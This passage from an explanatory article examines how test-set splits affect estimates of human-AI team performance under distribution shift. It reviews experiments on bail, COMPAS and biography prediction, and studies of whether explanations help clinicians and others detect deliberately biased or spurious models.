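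Balancing the labels, so that the test set has equal numbers of each outcome, makes accuracies easy to compare. But it also removes another kind of shift, so the test can't show that shift's effect. Groups of defendants can differ in how often they violate the terms of release, and Groh uses the standard term "prior probability shift" for a change in how common an outcome is while everything else stays the same.

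Unfamiliar defendants were also harder for people to predict. People's unaided accuracy fell by about 5 points in both sets of criminal records. The model lost its lead on the bail data only because its accuracy fell further, leaving people and the model both 5 or 6 points above guessing. Defendants under 25 may be less predictable than older ones, so their absence from the training data may not explain all of the model's drop. The split by length raises a similar doubt, since a short biography gives a word-counting model fewer words to use however it was trained. Unaided people, though, did better on the short biographies.

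Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe a way to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. They keep the test cases fixed and train a second model on a mixture that includes other cases from the unfamiliar group. In one dataset, a model trained to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields was 49.6% accurate in North America and other new locations. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to find, so the low score could be due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. But a model that had also trained on images from the test locations was 63.3% accurate, so most of the 14-point difference is probably due to the shift.

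For the bail data, this would mean adding some defendants under 25 to the training set and testing both models on other defendants under 25. Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison. A related dataset shows why it matters. Koh and colleagues examined records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and tried to predict who had one. Accuracy varied widely by race and location, but training models on the groups with the worst results did not help. Those groups, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, already made up more than 90% of the stops. The researchers suggest that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. A designer who had split these records by race or location might have wrongly concluded that the model did worse because the cases were unfamiliar, and that people could correct it.

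### Splitting by time, site or group

An age cut-off is easy to apply, but a court that adopts a risk model is more likely to face later cases, or cases from another county, than a sudden influx of young people. Groh recommends asking experts who and what the data represent, and when, where and why they were collected, then building test sets that vary in the ways the experts expect to make the model fail.

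A split by time trains the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares this with a random split, using readings taken every second aboard a Canadian Coast Guard ship. With a random split, almost every test reading had neighbors in the training set from moments before or after. Ten different random splits gave nearly identical results, but testing on later readings reversed the ranking of the two families of models. Repeating a random split therefore doesn't prevent misleading results, because every repetition tests the model on readings taken moments away from those it was trained on.

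The effect of time is often smaller. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) examined 2,047 datasets, 14 of which had a genuine order in time. On these 14, testing on a random split overstated AUC by an average of 0.023, after correcting for training set size. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. For credit card fraud, the overstatement was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions but only 0.013 on the full dataset. A time split can detect only changes that occur within the period the data covers. If a court introduces text reminders after the last recorded case, no split of the old records will show their effect.

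A group split puts all the records of one person, place or object in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a model can recognize a person, place or object from its training data during the test. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) tested models that identify people's activities from motion sensors. On one dataset, the average F1 score across activities was 0.967 with a random split and 0.935 when the test contained only new people. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) found a smaller difference for satellite images. Over 30 repetitions, AUC averaged 0.913 when patches of the same scene could appear in both the training and test sets and 0.903 when they could not. The random split gave the higher score in only 20 of the 30 repetitions.

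A designer can also test two kinds of unfamiliarity separately. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the movements of wild animals, has one test set of later observations and another of animals that never appear in the training data. It tests the new animals only on the later period as well, so that training data from neighboring animals doesn't leak information about them. A court could similarly keep one test set of later cases from the county used in training and another of cases from a county left out of training.

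Splitting data by site can produce large drops in accuracy. In one *WILDS* dataset, a model that looks for tumors in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate at the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% accurate at a new one. This comparison doesn't control for how difficult the new hospital's slides are. Koh and colleagues also selected the *WILDS* datasets because accuracy dropped on them, and left out several others where it dropped only modestly, such as some splits of Amazon and Yelp reviews. The benchmark shows that large drops occur in practice, but its figures can't be used to estimate how common they are.

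Averaging results over all the data from a new site can hide failures on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on scans from a hospital system that was not in the training data. Overall, models that did better on familiar scans also did better on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 scans, more than three quarters of the new data, the correlation was −0.60, so the models that did best on familiar scans tended to do worst.

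The researchers found this subset with an algorithm that searches for cases with the lowest possible correlation. Such a search could pick up chance patterns, so they checked the result on models that the search had not used. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the cases that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the subset is unlikely to be just a set of difficult scans. These subsets varied widely in size. In a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest clear one covered only 6% of the unfamiliar images. A human-AI experiment would benefit from breaking down the results within a new site, since a single average could hide the patients for whom a second opinion would help most.

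The spurious pattern may also hold at a new site. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets for unfamiliar data contain no shift that would make spurious patterns harmful. If the second hospital in the invented example also put markers on the scans of suspected patients, the model might still be 95% accurate there, and a split by hospital would not reveal that it relies on the markers.

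### Splits that make the test as hard as possible

An algorithm can search for a difficult split when there is no obvious attribute to split by. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tried this on seven language tasks in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*. Their adversarial split uses a group of similar texts far from the rest of the data as the test set. They compared it with random splits, with splits that put the longest sentences in the test set, and with new samples of the kind users would expect the model to handle, such as headlines from the same sources in a later year.

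They scored six of the tasks by error reduction, r = (p − b) / (1 − b), where p is the model's performance and b is a simple baseline's. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is equal to the baseline.

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Classifying words | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
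| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples for all seven tasks. Adversarial splits came closest on average, but they still overestimated performance on four tasks and underestimated it on the other three. Splitting by length made three tasks easier than a random split did, though one only slightly. Random splits could also make the worse model look better. Removing one component from the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits but raised it on the new sample. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that several independent test sets are better than any division of existing data, and that biased splits are the second-best option.

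Larson and Shah (2026) have since collected 31 splitting methods in a software library, *Splytters*. Across five text classification datasets, their adversarial splits lowered class-averaged accuracy by up to 36.1 points compared with a random split. But test cases that differ from the training data are not always harder. On a dataset of sentences labeled for sentiment, one method produced training and test sets so different that a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. The sentiment model's accuracy did not drop, because the sets differed mainly in sentence length and the model handled short and long sentences about equally well.

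One method, adapted from Reif and Schwartz (2023), targets spurious patterns directly. It groups similar cases into clusters, then puts cases with their cluster's most common label in the training set and the exceptions in the test set. If the test set would otherwise be too small, it also includes the exceptions' nearest neighbors. Larson and Shah found that this split was the hardest on three of the five datasets, where it cut accuracy by 16 to 33 points.

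In the invented example of the scans, such a method could put the 190 cases where the marker is right into the training set and the 10 where it is wrong into the test set. The model would score 0% and the person about 75%. This split collects the revealing cases efficiently, but it exaggerates the model's weakness, since no hospital sees only patients whose markers are wrong. It may also fill the test set with errors in the data, because a mislabeled case also looks like an exception. This kind of split can show whether people notice a bad pattern, but it can't be used to estimate how often noticing it would improve decisions.

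### When a random split is the right choice

If staff will use the model on the same mix of cases it was trained on, a random split correctly estimates how well it will perform. *Model validation in machine learning* says that mixing sites in the training and test sets can be appropriate when the model will serve the same mix of established sites. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* finds that random testing is adequate for typical benchmark datasets with no structure in time. At the first hospital in the example, the person is 20 points worse than the model as long as technicians keep using the marker the same way. A test on other hospitals' scans would give the first hospital's doctors a bad reason to overrule the model.

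An experiment on unfamiliar cases also needs to test a random sample of familiar ones. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people contribute more when the data change or the same amount everywhere. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a random fifth of the familiar cases for testing.

Results from both kinds of test can then be weighted by how often each kind of case is likely to occur. Suppose a share q of a hospital network's scans will come from places like the second hospital. The person's advantage over the model, in points, is

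25q − 20(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is greater than 20/45, or about 44%. A test set that is half unfamiliar would therefore favor the person slightly, even if only a tenth of the network's scans were unfamiliar and the model were far better overall.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some cases are missing from every split. Liu and colleagues could include only defendants whom a judge had released before trial, since those who stayed in jail have no outcome to record. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down, who never get the chance to repay.

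Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and the judge detains 40 of them because of something the file leaves out, such as a threat made in court. Of the 60 released, 12 (20%) violate the terms of their release. Suppose 20 of the 40 detained defendants would also have violated them. The true rate for people with this file is 32%, but a model trained on the released defendants learns 20%. Splitting the data by age, county or date won't reveal the error, because every test set also consists of released defendants. If the court relied on the model and released all 100, it would expect 20 violations and get 32.

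The missing cases also affect estimates of what the judge contributes. The judge knew something important about the 40 detained defendants that the model did not, but the test excludes them. The opportunity measured on the other 60 could therefore be much too small. It could also be too large, if judges often detain people for bad reasons and those mistakes never show up in the data.

If judges relied only on what is in the file, the relation between file and outcome would be the same for released and detained defendants. The data would still contain few people with the kinds of records that usually lead to detention, so a court that began to release more of them would give the model unfamiliar cases. Unusual defendants are also rare in the bail data because the researchers, to protect privacy, kept only people whose seven attributes exactly matched those of at least two others.

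Designers can partly remedy this problem where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges release more defendants than others. They could train the model on defendants released by strict judges and test it on those released by lenient ones. The test would then include some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and their outcomes would be known. It would still leave out defendants whom even the most lenient judge keeps in jail.

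## Running the experiment and reading its results

Liu and colleagues ran the same experiment on all three datasets: the bail records (which they call ICPSR), the COMPAS records and the BIOS biographies. For each dataset, they recruited 1,296 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant judged 20 cases, 10 drawn at random from the 180 familiar ones and 10 from the 180 unfamiliar ones.

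The models were linear. Each one gives every attribute or word a fixed weight and adds up the weights that apply to a case, so an interface can show exactly how much each attribute or word contributed to a prediction. Liu and colleagues chose linear models partly for this reason and partly because earlier work had found that people did better with explanations of simple models.

Participants began with a training phase. Those who got help saw five or six cases, which an algorithm had picked to cover the attributes or words that matter most to the model. They predicted each outcome, saw the correct answer, and then took a short quiz on what had pushed the model's prediction one way or the other. Participants then moved on to the 20 test cases.

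Static help consisted of the model's prediction and colors showing which way each attribute, or each of the ten most important words, had pushed it. Interactive help added controls. A participant could change a defendant's age or number of prior arrests to see whether the prediction changed, or delete words from a biography, and could look up the weights. Liu and colleagues combined these into six conditions with 216 participants each:

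| Help in training | Help on the test cases |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

They included conditions with help only in training because, ideally, people would learn enough from the model to outperform it without seeing its predictions.

No group saw the predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the explanations. The group with no help also trained on only two cases, so it had less practice than the others. About 12 people in each condition judged each case. Recruiting more would have made the results for these 360 cases more precise, but would not have shown whether they hold for other defendants or biographies.

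### Comparing the team and the model on the same cases

The main measure is accuracy gain, which compares the team's accuracy with the model's on the same cases. Accuracy alone would be misleading because the model does so much worse on unfamiliar cases. On the bail data, people did better relative to the model on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, even though their own accuracy was significantly lower on the unfamiliar cases in five of the six conditions. That drop alone would make it look as if people have less to contribute when the data change.

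The comparison has to use the same cases because each participant saw a different random draw. A model that is 68% accurate will usually get between 4 and 9 of 10 random cases right, so it was much more accurate on some participants' cases than on others'. These differences mostly average out over 216 participants, but the model's accuracy on the cases the unaided group saw still differed from its accuracy on the full set by up to 1.2 points. On unfamiliar bail cases, unaided people led the model by only 0.9 points, so an error of 1.2 points could have created or hidden that lead.

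Accuracy gain doesn't distinguish someone who copies every prediction from someone who rejects equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, because both have a gain of zero. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how often people agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy gain also counts all mistakes equally, although jailing someone who would have come to court and releasing someone who commits a crime cause very different harms.

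### People and the model working alone

The group with no help shows what people could do by themselves. Each cell gives the result on familiar cases, then on unfamiliar ones.

| | Bail | COMPAS | BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 60.9% → 55.9% | 60.0% → 54.5% | 63.5% → 68.4% |
| Model alone | 68.4% → 55.0% | 65.5% → 56.1% | 84.1% → 76.6% |
| People minus model, in points | −7.5 → +0.9 | −5.5 → −1.6 | −20.6 → −8.2 |
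| Change in the gap | +8.4 | +3.9 | +12.4 |
| – due to the model | +13.4 | +9.4 | +7.5 |
| – due to people | −5.0 | −5.5 | +4.9 |

The gap moved in people's favor on all three datasets, but on the criminal records this was only because the model got worse. On the biographies, people's improvement accounts for about two fifths of the change. The way Liu and colleagues chose the sample probably overstates the model's losses somewhat.

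People also had less accuracy to lose. Random guessing is right 50% of the time on the criminal records, so on familiar bail cases people were 10.9 points better than guessing and the model was 18.4 points better. On unfamiliar cases, people kept 54% of that advantage and the model kept 27%. On COMPAS, people kept 45% and the model kept 39%. If young defendants were simply harder to predict, people and the model should lose about the same proportion of their advantage, which is close to what happened on COMPAS. On bail, the model seems to have had particular trouble with unfamiliar defendants.

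Even on the bail data, these numbers give a court little reason to prefer people. If a share q of its cases are unfamiliar, the difference between people and the model, in points, is

0.9q − 7.5(1 − q) = 8.4q − 7.5

People do better than the model only if q is above 89%. If a tenth of the defendants are under 25, a court that relied on people for every case would be 6.7 percentage points less accurate than one that relied on the model.

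The court could instead use the model for familiar defendants and people for unfamiliar ones. This would gain 0.9q points over using the model for everyone. If a tenth of the defendants were unfamiliar, people would judge 100 of every 1,000 cases, and the court would make about one more correct decision. The same policy would lose 1.6q points on COMPAS and 8.2q on the biographies. To gain much more, people would have to work with the model and recognize which of its predictions to reject.

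### How the teams did

On familiar cases, people did significantly worse than the model in every condition on every dataset (p < 0.001). The same was true for unfamiliar biographies. On unfamiliar criminal records, the accuracy gap was smaller. People were more accurate than the model in four of the six conditions on the bail data and in one condition on COMPAS, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

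The positive results on the bail data are also weak evidence for teams, because one of the four groups judged the test cases without seeing any predictions. That group had trained with interactive explanations and had the highest gain. This could mean that people do best if they learn from the model and then decide alone, but the differences between conditions were not significant either (p = 0.184).

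According to the paper's introduction, teams "can occasionally outperform AI" on unfamiliar cases in recidivism prediction, though the difference is small. These tests instead support the conclusion in the results section that teams failed to outperform the model on unfamiliar cases.

A small benefit is still possible. Each condition produced 2,160 judgments of unfamiliar cases. If participants disagreed with the model on a quarter of them, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would extend about 2 points either way. The experiment would usually have missed a true gain of 1 point but would almost certainly have detected one of 5 points.

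There is stronger evidence that the gap between teams and the model narrows on unfamiliar cases. It was significantly smaller in every condition for the biographies and in all but one for the bail data. The paper is inconsistent about COMPAS. The text reports a significant difference in all six conditions, but a figure caption excludes the condition in which people had no help.

Surprisingly, help from the model did not significantly improve people's performance on the criminal records, even though a participant who simply copied its predictions on familiar bail cases would have scored 7.5 points higher than unaided people did. Help usually makes people better, but not as good as the model. The biographies followed that pattern. People who saw predictions during the test clearly did better than those who didn't on familiar cases, and in most comparisons on unfamiliar ones.

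### When people agreed with the model

The agreement rates show where the narrowing came from. In a yes-or-no task, let m be the model's accuracy, a the share of its right predictions that people agree with, and o the share of its wrong predictions that they agree with, which is the rate of overtrust. Then

accuracy gain = (1 − m)(1 − o) − m(1 − a)

The first term counts wrong predictions that people reject, and the second counts right predictions that they reject.

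On familiar criminal records, people generally agreed with the model about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. If a and o are equal, the formula becomes

accuracy gain = −(1 − a)(2m − 1)

Unaided people had a gain of −7.5 points on familiar bail cases, and the model's accuracy was 68.4%, so 1 − a is about 20%. They were as accurate as someone who copies the model's predictions but reverses one in five at random.

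Reversing predictions at random lowers accuracy less when the model is less accurate to begin with. If a model is 55% accurate, reversing a fifth of its predictions at random lowers accuracy by 2 points, compared with 7.5 for the more accurate model. So about 5.5 of the 8.4 points by which the gap narrowed would have appeared even if people had no idea which predictions were wrong, which leaves about 3 points for skill at telling wrong predictions from right ones. On COMPAS, by the same calculation, random reversal accounts for 3.3 of the 3.9 points and leaves almost nothing for skill.

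Liu and colleagues give more weight to skill. On unfamiliar criminal records, people agreed with the model about 10 points less often overall. Overtrust fell significantly in all six conditions on the bail data and in three on COMPAS. The researchers take this as a sign that people recognize when the model is more likely to be wrong.

But half of the groups could not see the predictions during the test, so people in those groups could not have been distrusting them. "Agreement" there means only that people reached the same answer as the model on their own. Their overtrust fell too, which shows that people's own judgments differ more from the model's on young defendants. That difference could help a team of a person and a model, but it isn't the same as people looking at a prediction and noticing that it is wrong.

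Seeing the predictions may even have made people less selective. Across the bail and COMPAS data, six groups saw predictions during the test and six did not. By the tests in the paper's main text, five of the six groups without predictions agreed significantly more with right answers than with wrong ones on unfamiliar cases, but only two of the six groups with predictions did. Overtrust was also generally higher among people who saw the predictions. Comparing which results reach significance is only suggestive, but the pattern fits the lack of any benefit from help on these two datasets.

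The gap in the biographies narrowed for a different reason. People accepted more of the model's right predictions when the text was short, while overtrust hardly changed in most conditions. Rejecting right predictions does a lot of harm in this task because the model is right on 84% of familiar biographies. Rejecting a wrong prediction helps only if the person then picks the right profession from the remaining four.

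According to Liu and colleagues, people may feel confident when they have a long biography to read and overrule the model too readily, but rely on it when the text is short. That can't be the whole explanation, since people who didn't see the model's predictions also matched more of its correct ones on short biographies, and their own accuracy was 4.9 points higher there. Short biographies may be easier for people, perhaps because they mention the person's job with fewer distracting details.

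The researchers suggest designing the interface for the task, so that it helps people find reasons to reject predictions in one setting and reasons to accept them in another. A designer would first need to know whether people are accepting wrong predictions or rejecting correct ones, which the overall accuracy gain can't show.

### Explanations that people could explore

Liu and colleagues expected people to judge predictions better if they could experiment with the model. But people with interactive explanations were not significantly more accurate than people with static ones on any dataset, nor did they reject significantly more wrong predictions. On the bail data, the group with interactive explanations throughout had the highest overtrust. People in the interactive conditions also took longer, with a median of 12 minutes compared with 7 for the others.

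On both sets of criminal records, participants with interactive explanations were nevertheless significantly more likely to call the help they got during the test useful. A designer who relied on user satisfaction would therefore have chosen the slower interface without gaining any accuracy.

In an exit survey, participants who worked with the criminal records named the three attributes that had influenced them most. On the bail data, people who had used the controls were more likely to name age and type of offense and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three attributes most strongly correlated with the outcome. On COMPAS, they were more likely to name race and sex. Liu and colleagues warn that interactive explanations might reinforce human biases.

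The results for age and race are harder to interpret. Race is one of the three attributes most correlated with re-arrest in the COMPAS data, so the researchers grant that paying attention to it may be somewhat justified for prediction, though they say a deployed model should not include it. Some defendants were unfamiliar because of their age, so someone who noticed that a defendant was 19 and wondered whether the model's usual rules applied would also have named age in the survey. The survey can't distinguish that person from someone who thinks all young people are dangerous.

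An earlier pilot study gives some idea of how people reasoned. Fifteen people from the University of Colorado Boulder, most of them students, thought aloud on video calls while they judged bail cases and biographies. They tended to reject the model's prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuition. For example, the bail model had learned that defendants charged with violent offenses were less likely to violate the terms of their release. One participant asked why and expected the opposite. Another considered drug offenses minor and rejected a prediction that treated them as a sign of risk.

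The pattern for violent offenses is counterintuitive but may well be valid. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing a serious charge behave carefully because a violation would have dire consequences. The pattern may also arise because the data include only defendants whom a judge released. If judges release people charged with violence only when something else about them is reassuring, those defendants will look safer than others. The participant's objection would then be wrong for the defendants in the data, but it could become right if the court began releasing these defendants more freely.

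Other participants fixed on a few patterns. One had seen training cases in which defendants with a drug charge had also previously failed to appear in court. When a new defendant had the drug charge but no such failure, the participant predicted that he would comply, without considering the rest of the file. Some people ignored the controls unless prompted, and others played with them at length. "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do," one said. Before running the main experiment, Liu and colleagues added a demonstration video and a reminder of how often participants had used the controls, but they still found no benefit.

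### Limits and replications

The hypothesis is that people can correct a model because they understand the task, but online workers have no special knowledge of bail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the workers did better than guessing and were about as accurate as the model on unfamiliar defendants, so the standard to beat was low, and that judges find such predictions hard too. These points justify running the experiment, but an experienced judge might still notice more. The workers also saw correct answers for at most six training cases, which gave them little practice in learning when the model fails.

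Another experiment suggests that the balanced test sets made people look better at prediction than they are. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, collected 32,250 predictions from 645 online participants, some of whom learned after each prediction whether it was right. On COMPAS cases in which 48% of defendants were arrested again, people were 64% accurate with this feedback and 62% without it, compared with 68% for a simple statistical model. The model was 89% accurate at predicting arrest for a violent crime, which happened to 11% of defendants, while people were 83% accurate with feedback and only 60% without it.

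Predicting that nobody will be arrested also gives 89% accuracy in that second task, so the model's score is less impressive than it looks. People did badly because they overestimated the risk, even though the instructions repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, half of the defendants had violated the terms of their release. In a court where far fewer do, unaided people might again do much worse than the model, on both familiar and unfamiliar defendants.

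Fuller files may not help people much. Lin and colleagues gave some participants ten more facts about each person, such as employment and substance use. These barely improved people's predictions, but they improved the statistical model's ranking of defendants by risk. In one dataset, the half of defendants whom people rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison or jail, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The model's riskiest half included 80%. These participants were not judges either, but the result fits the older finding that extra information often doesn't make people more accurate than a formula.

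The use of linear models also limits the results. A more flexible model might be more accurate on familiar cases, which would widen the gap people have to close on those cases. Liu and colleagues expect its explanations to be even harder to understand, because participants struggled to make sense of a single weight for violent offenses.

Each dataset had only one kind of shift, in age or in length of text. The results may not carry over to a new court or a later year. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested how well a way of combining human and model estimates transfers to new topics. The method was a weighted sum,

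estimate = β₀ + β₁ · (human estimate) + β₂ · (model estimate)

with weights fitted on some topics and tested on one left out. On one group of forecasting questions, about prices, weights from other topics worked better than weights fitted to the same topic. Elsewhere the transfer was sometimes worse, and this sometimes coincided with a large change in how closely human estimates followed the model's. The paper concludes that such changes are difficult to anticipate. A court therefore can't assume that judges who correct a model well for young defendants will also do so for defendants from another county.

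In an experiment also published in 2021, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin studied people who, according to Liu and colleagues, were aware of a distribution shift. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that participants relied on the model more on unfamiliar data, where it performed worse. The drop in agreement on the criminal records is therefore not a general rule, and telling people about a shift may not be enough to make them cautious.

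The closest study to a replication reuses the biography task, with the same five professions but no distribution shift. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 13 people judged 16 biographies alone and then again with a model's help. Colored words, much like the static help in the earlier experiment, raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Showing the two most similar biographies from the training data, with the model's prediction and the correct answer for each, raised it to 71.2%. The model scored 62.5%, so people with its help did better than either people or the model alone.

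The model was that weak only because the researchers had deliberately included extra cases that it got wrong. Its accuracy on a normal test set was 75.4%. People who saw the similar biographies answered correctly in 85% of the cases where the model was right and 49% of those where it was wrong. If those rates held at the model's normal accuracy, the team would score 75.8%, and its lead over the model would shrink from almost 9 points to less than half a point.

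## Helping people spot spurious patterns

An explanation might help people decide which predictions to reject by showing them that a model relies on a spurious pattern. But seeing the pattern is only the start. Take the invented model that diagnosed a disease from a technician's marker on the scan. At the second hospital, where the marker shows only which machine took the scan, a doctor who wants to correct the model has to do four things:

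1. See that the model relies on the marker.
2. Judge that the marker has nothing to do with the disease there.
3. Infer which predictions this spoils. At the second hospital it makes all of them worthless, while at the first the marker still works.
4. Make a better diagnosis from the anatomy.

If doctors completed each of the four steps 80% of the time after completing the one before, they would correct only 41% of the errors. A doctor who is already certain of the diagnosis can skip the first three steps, but then the explanation hasn't helped.

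### Clinicians and biased models

In a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect professionals from a biased model. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each participant judged two patients without help and six with a model's predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model.

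The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists the planted patterns. Each participant saw only one of them, and the predictions for the other two diseases were normal.

| Disease | The biased model always rated it highly likely for |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | Patients with a body mass index of 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | Patients aged 80 or over |
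| COPD | X-rays with a particular pre-processing filter |

About half of the participants also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. In a patient with pneumonia, the normal model's map highlighted the lung. The biased model's map highlighted bones because low bone density is a sign of age, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For heart failure, the biased model's map highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to notice them.

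| Help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 68.3% to 77.8% |
| Normal model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Normal model and heat map | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heat map | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points, about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have recovered none of the loss or almost two thirds of it. They also added 1.5 points with the normal model, so there is little sign that they were especially useful when the model was wrong. Most of the harm from the biased predictions came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have, and the maps did little to prevent this.

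These results don't show how many clinicians recognized the bias. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes the study's conclusion that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models", but the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, and a clinician could recognize the bias and still get the diagnosis wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants were not aware that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics. That figure describes their general knowledge of AI, and someone who had never heard of such bias could still have wondered why the model relied on bones.

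Some clinicians may have noticed the pattern and found it reasonable. Older people get pneumonia more often, and obesity raises the risk of heart failure, so a model that relies on signs of age or obesity might not seem broken. The filter has no such medical meaning, but the overall figures combine all three patterns, so it's unclear from them whether clinicians were misled less by the filter than by the other two.

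A heat map also shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not the rule behind it. A clinician who sees highlighted vertebrae may suspect a problem without guessing that the model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80. The clinician then may not know which other predictions to distrust. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers suggested describing the model's reasoning in text and giving clinicians more practice with explanations.

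Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a recent review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the further gain was not statistically significant. In another experiment the review describes, 118 people who were not medical experts understood and trusted a model more when its explanations were counterfactual, showing how an image would have to change to get a different prediction. Greater trust is a benefit only if the model deserves it, so this result doesn't show that such explanations would help people spot a spurious pattern.

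### Finding a pattern that nobody has named

Earlier results were more hopeful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behavior on inputs similar to that case. To test whether explanations reveal spurious patterns, they trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and the classifier learned to call any animal on snow a wolf.

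Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

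In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a harder situation, in which the user doesn't know what pattern to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They also planted these signals in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They compared models that relied on the planted signal with models that did not.

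One comparison scored the similarity between heat maps, with 0.2 to 0.4 counting as weak and more than 0.75 as high. When a flawed model was given hand X-rays with the tag, four kinds of heat map matched the tag's location, scoring 0.65 to 0.81. A user who already suspects the tag can use these maps to confirm the suspicion. But the maps for sound models on the same images also matched the tag, scoring 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model depends on it.

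An unsuspecting user might happen to inspect X-rays without the tag. On these, the maps for flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. By their own scale, though, three of the methods produced maps that were only weakly similar, so the maps did differ between the models. But a user with only the flawed model has no other maps to compare, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares models with and without a spurious pattern, and argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown patterns. This is more useful to a developer who can train a second model than to a doctor looking at one patient.

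Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
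|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, heat maps and named concepts lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, so people became unsure about it but didn't reject it. People who saw influential training images gave both models the same rating. Only people who were warned and saw the importance of named concepts rejected the flawed model. That method measures how much the predictions depend on each concept, such as stripes, and someone has to choose the concepts in advance. A warning without an explanation didn't help.

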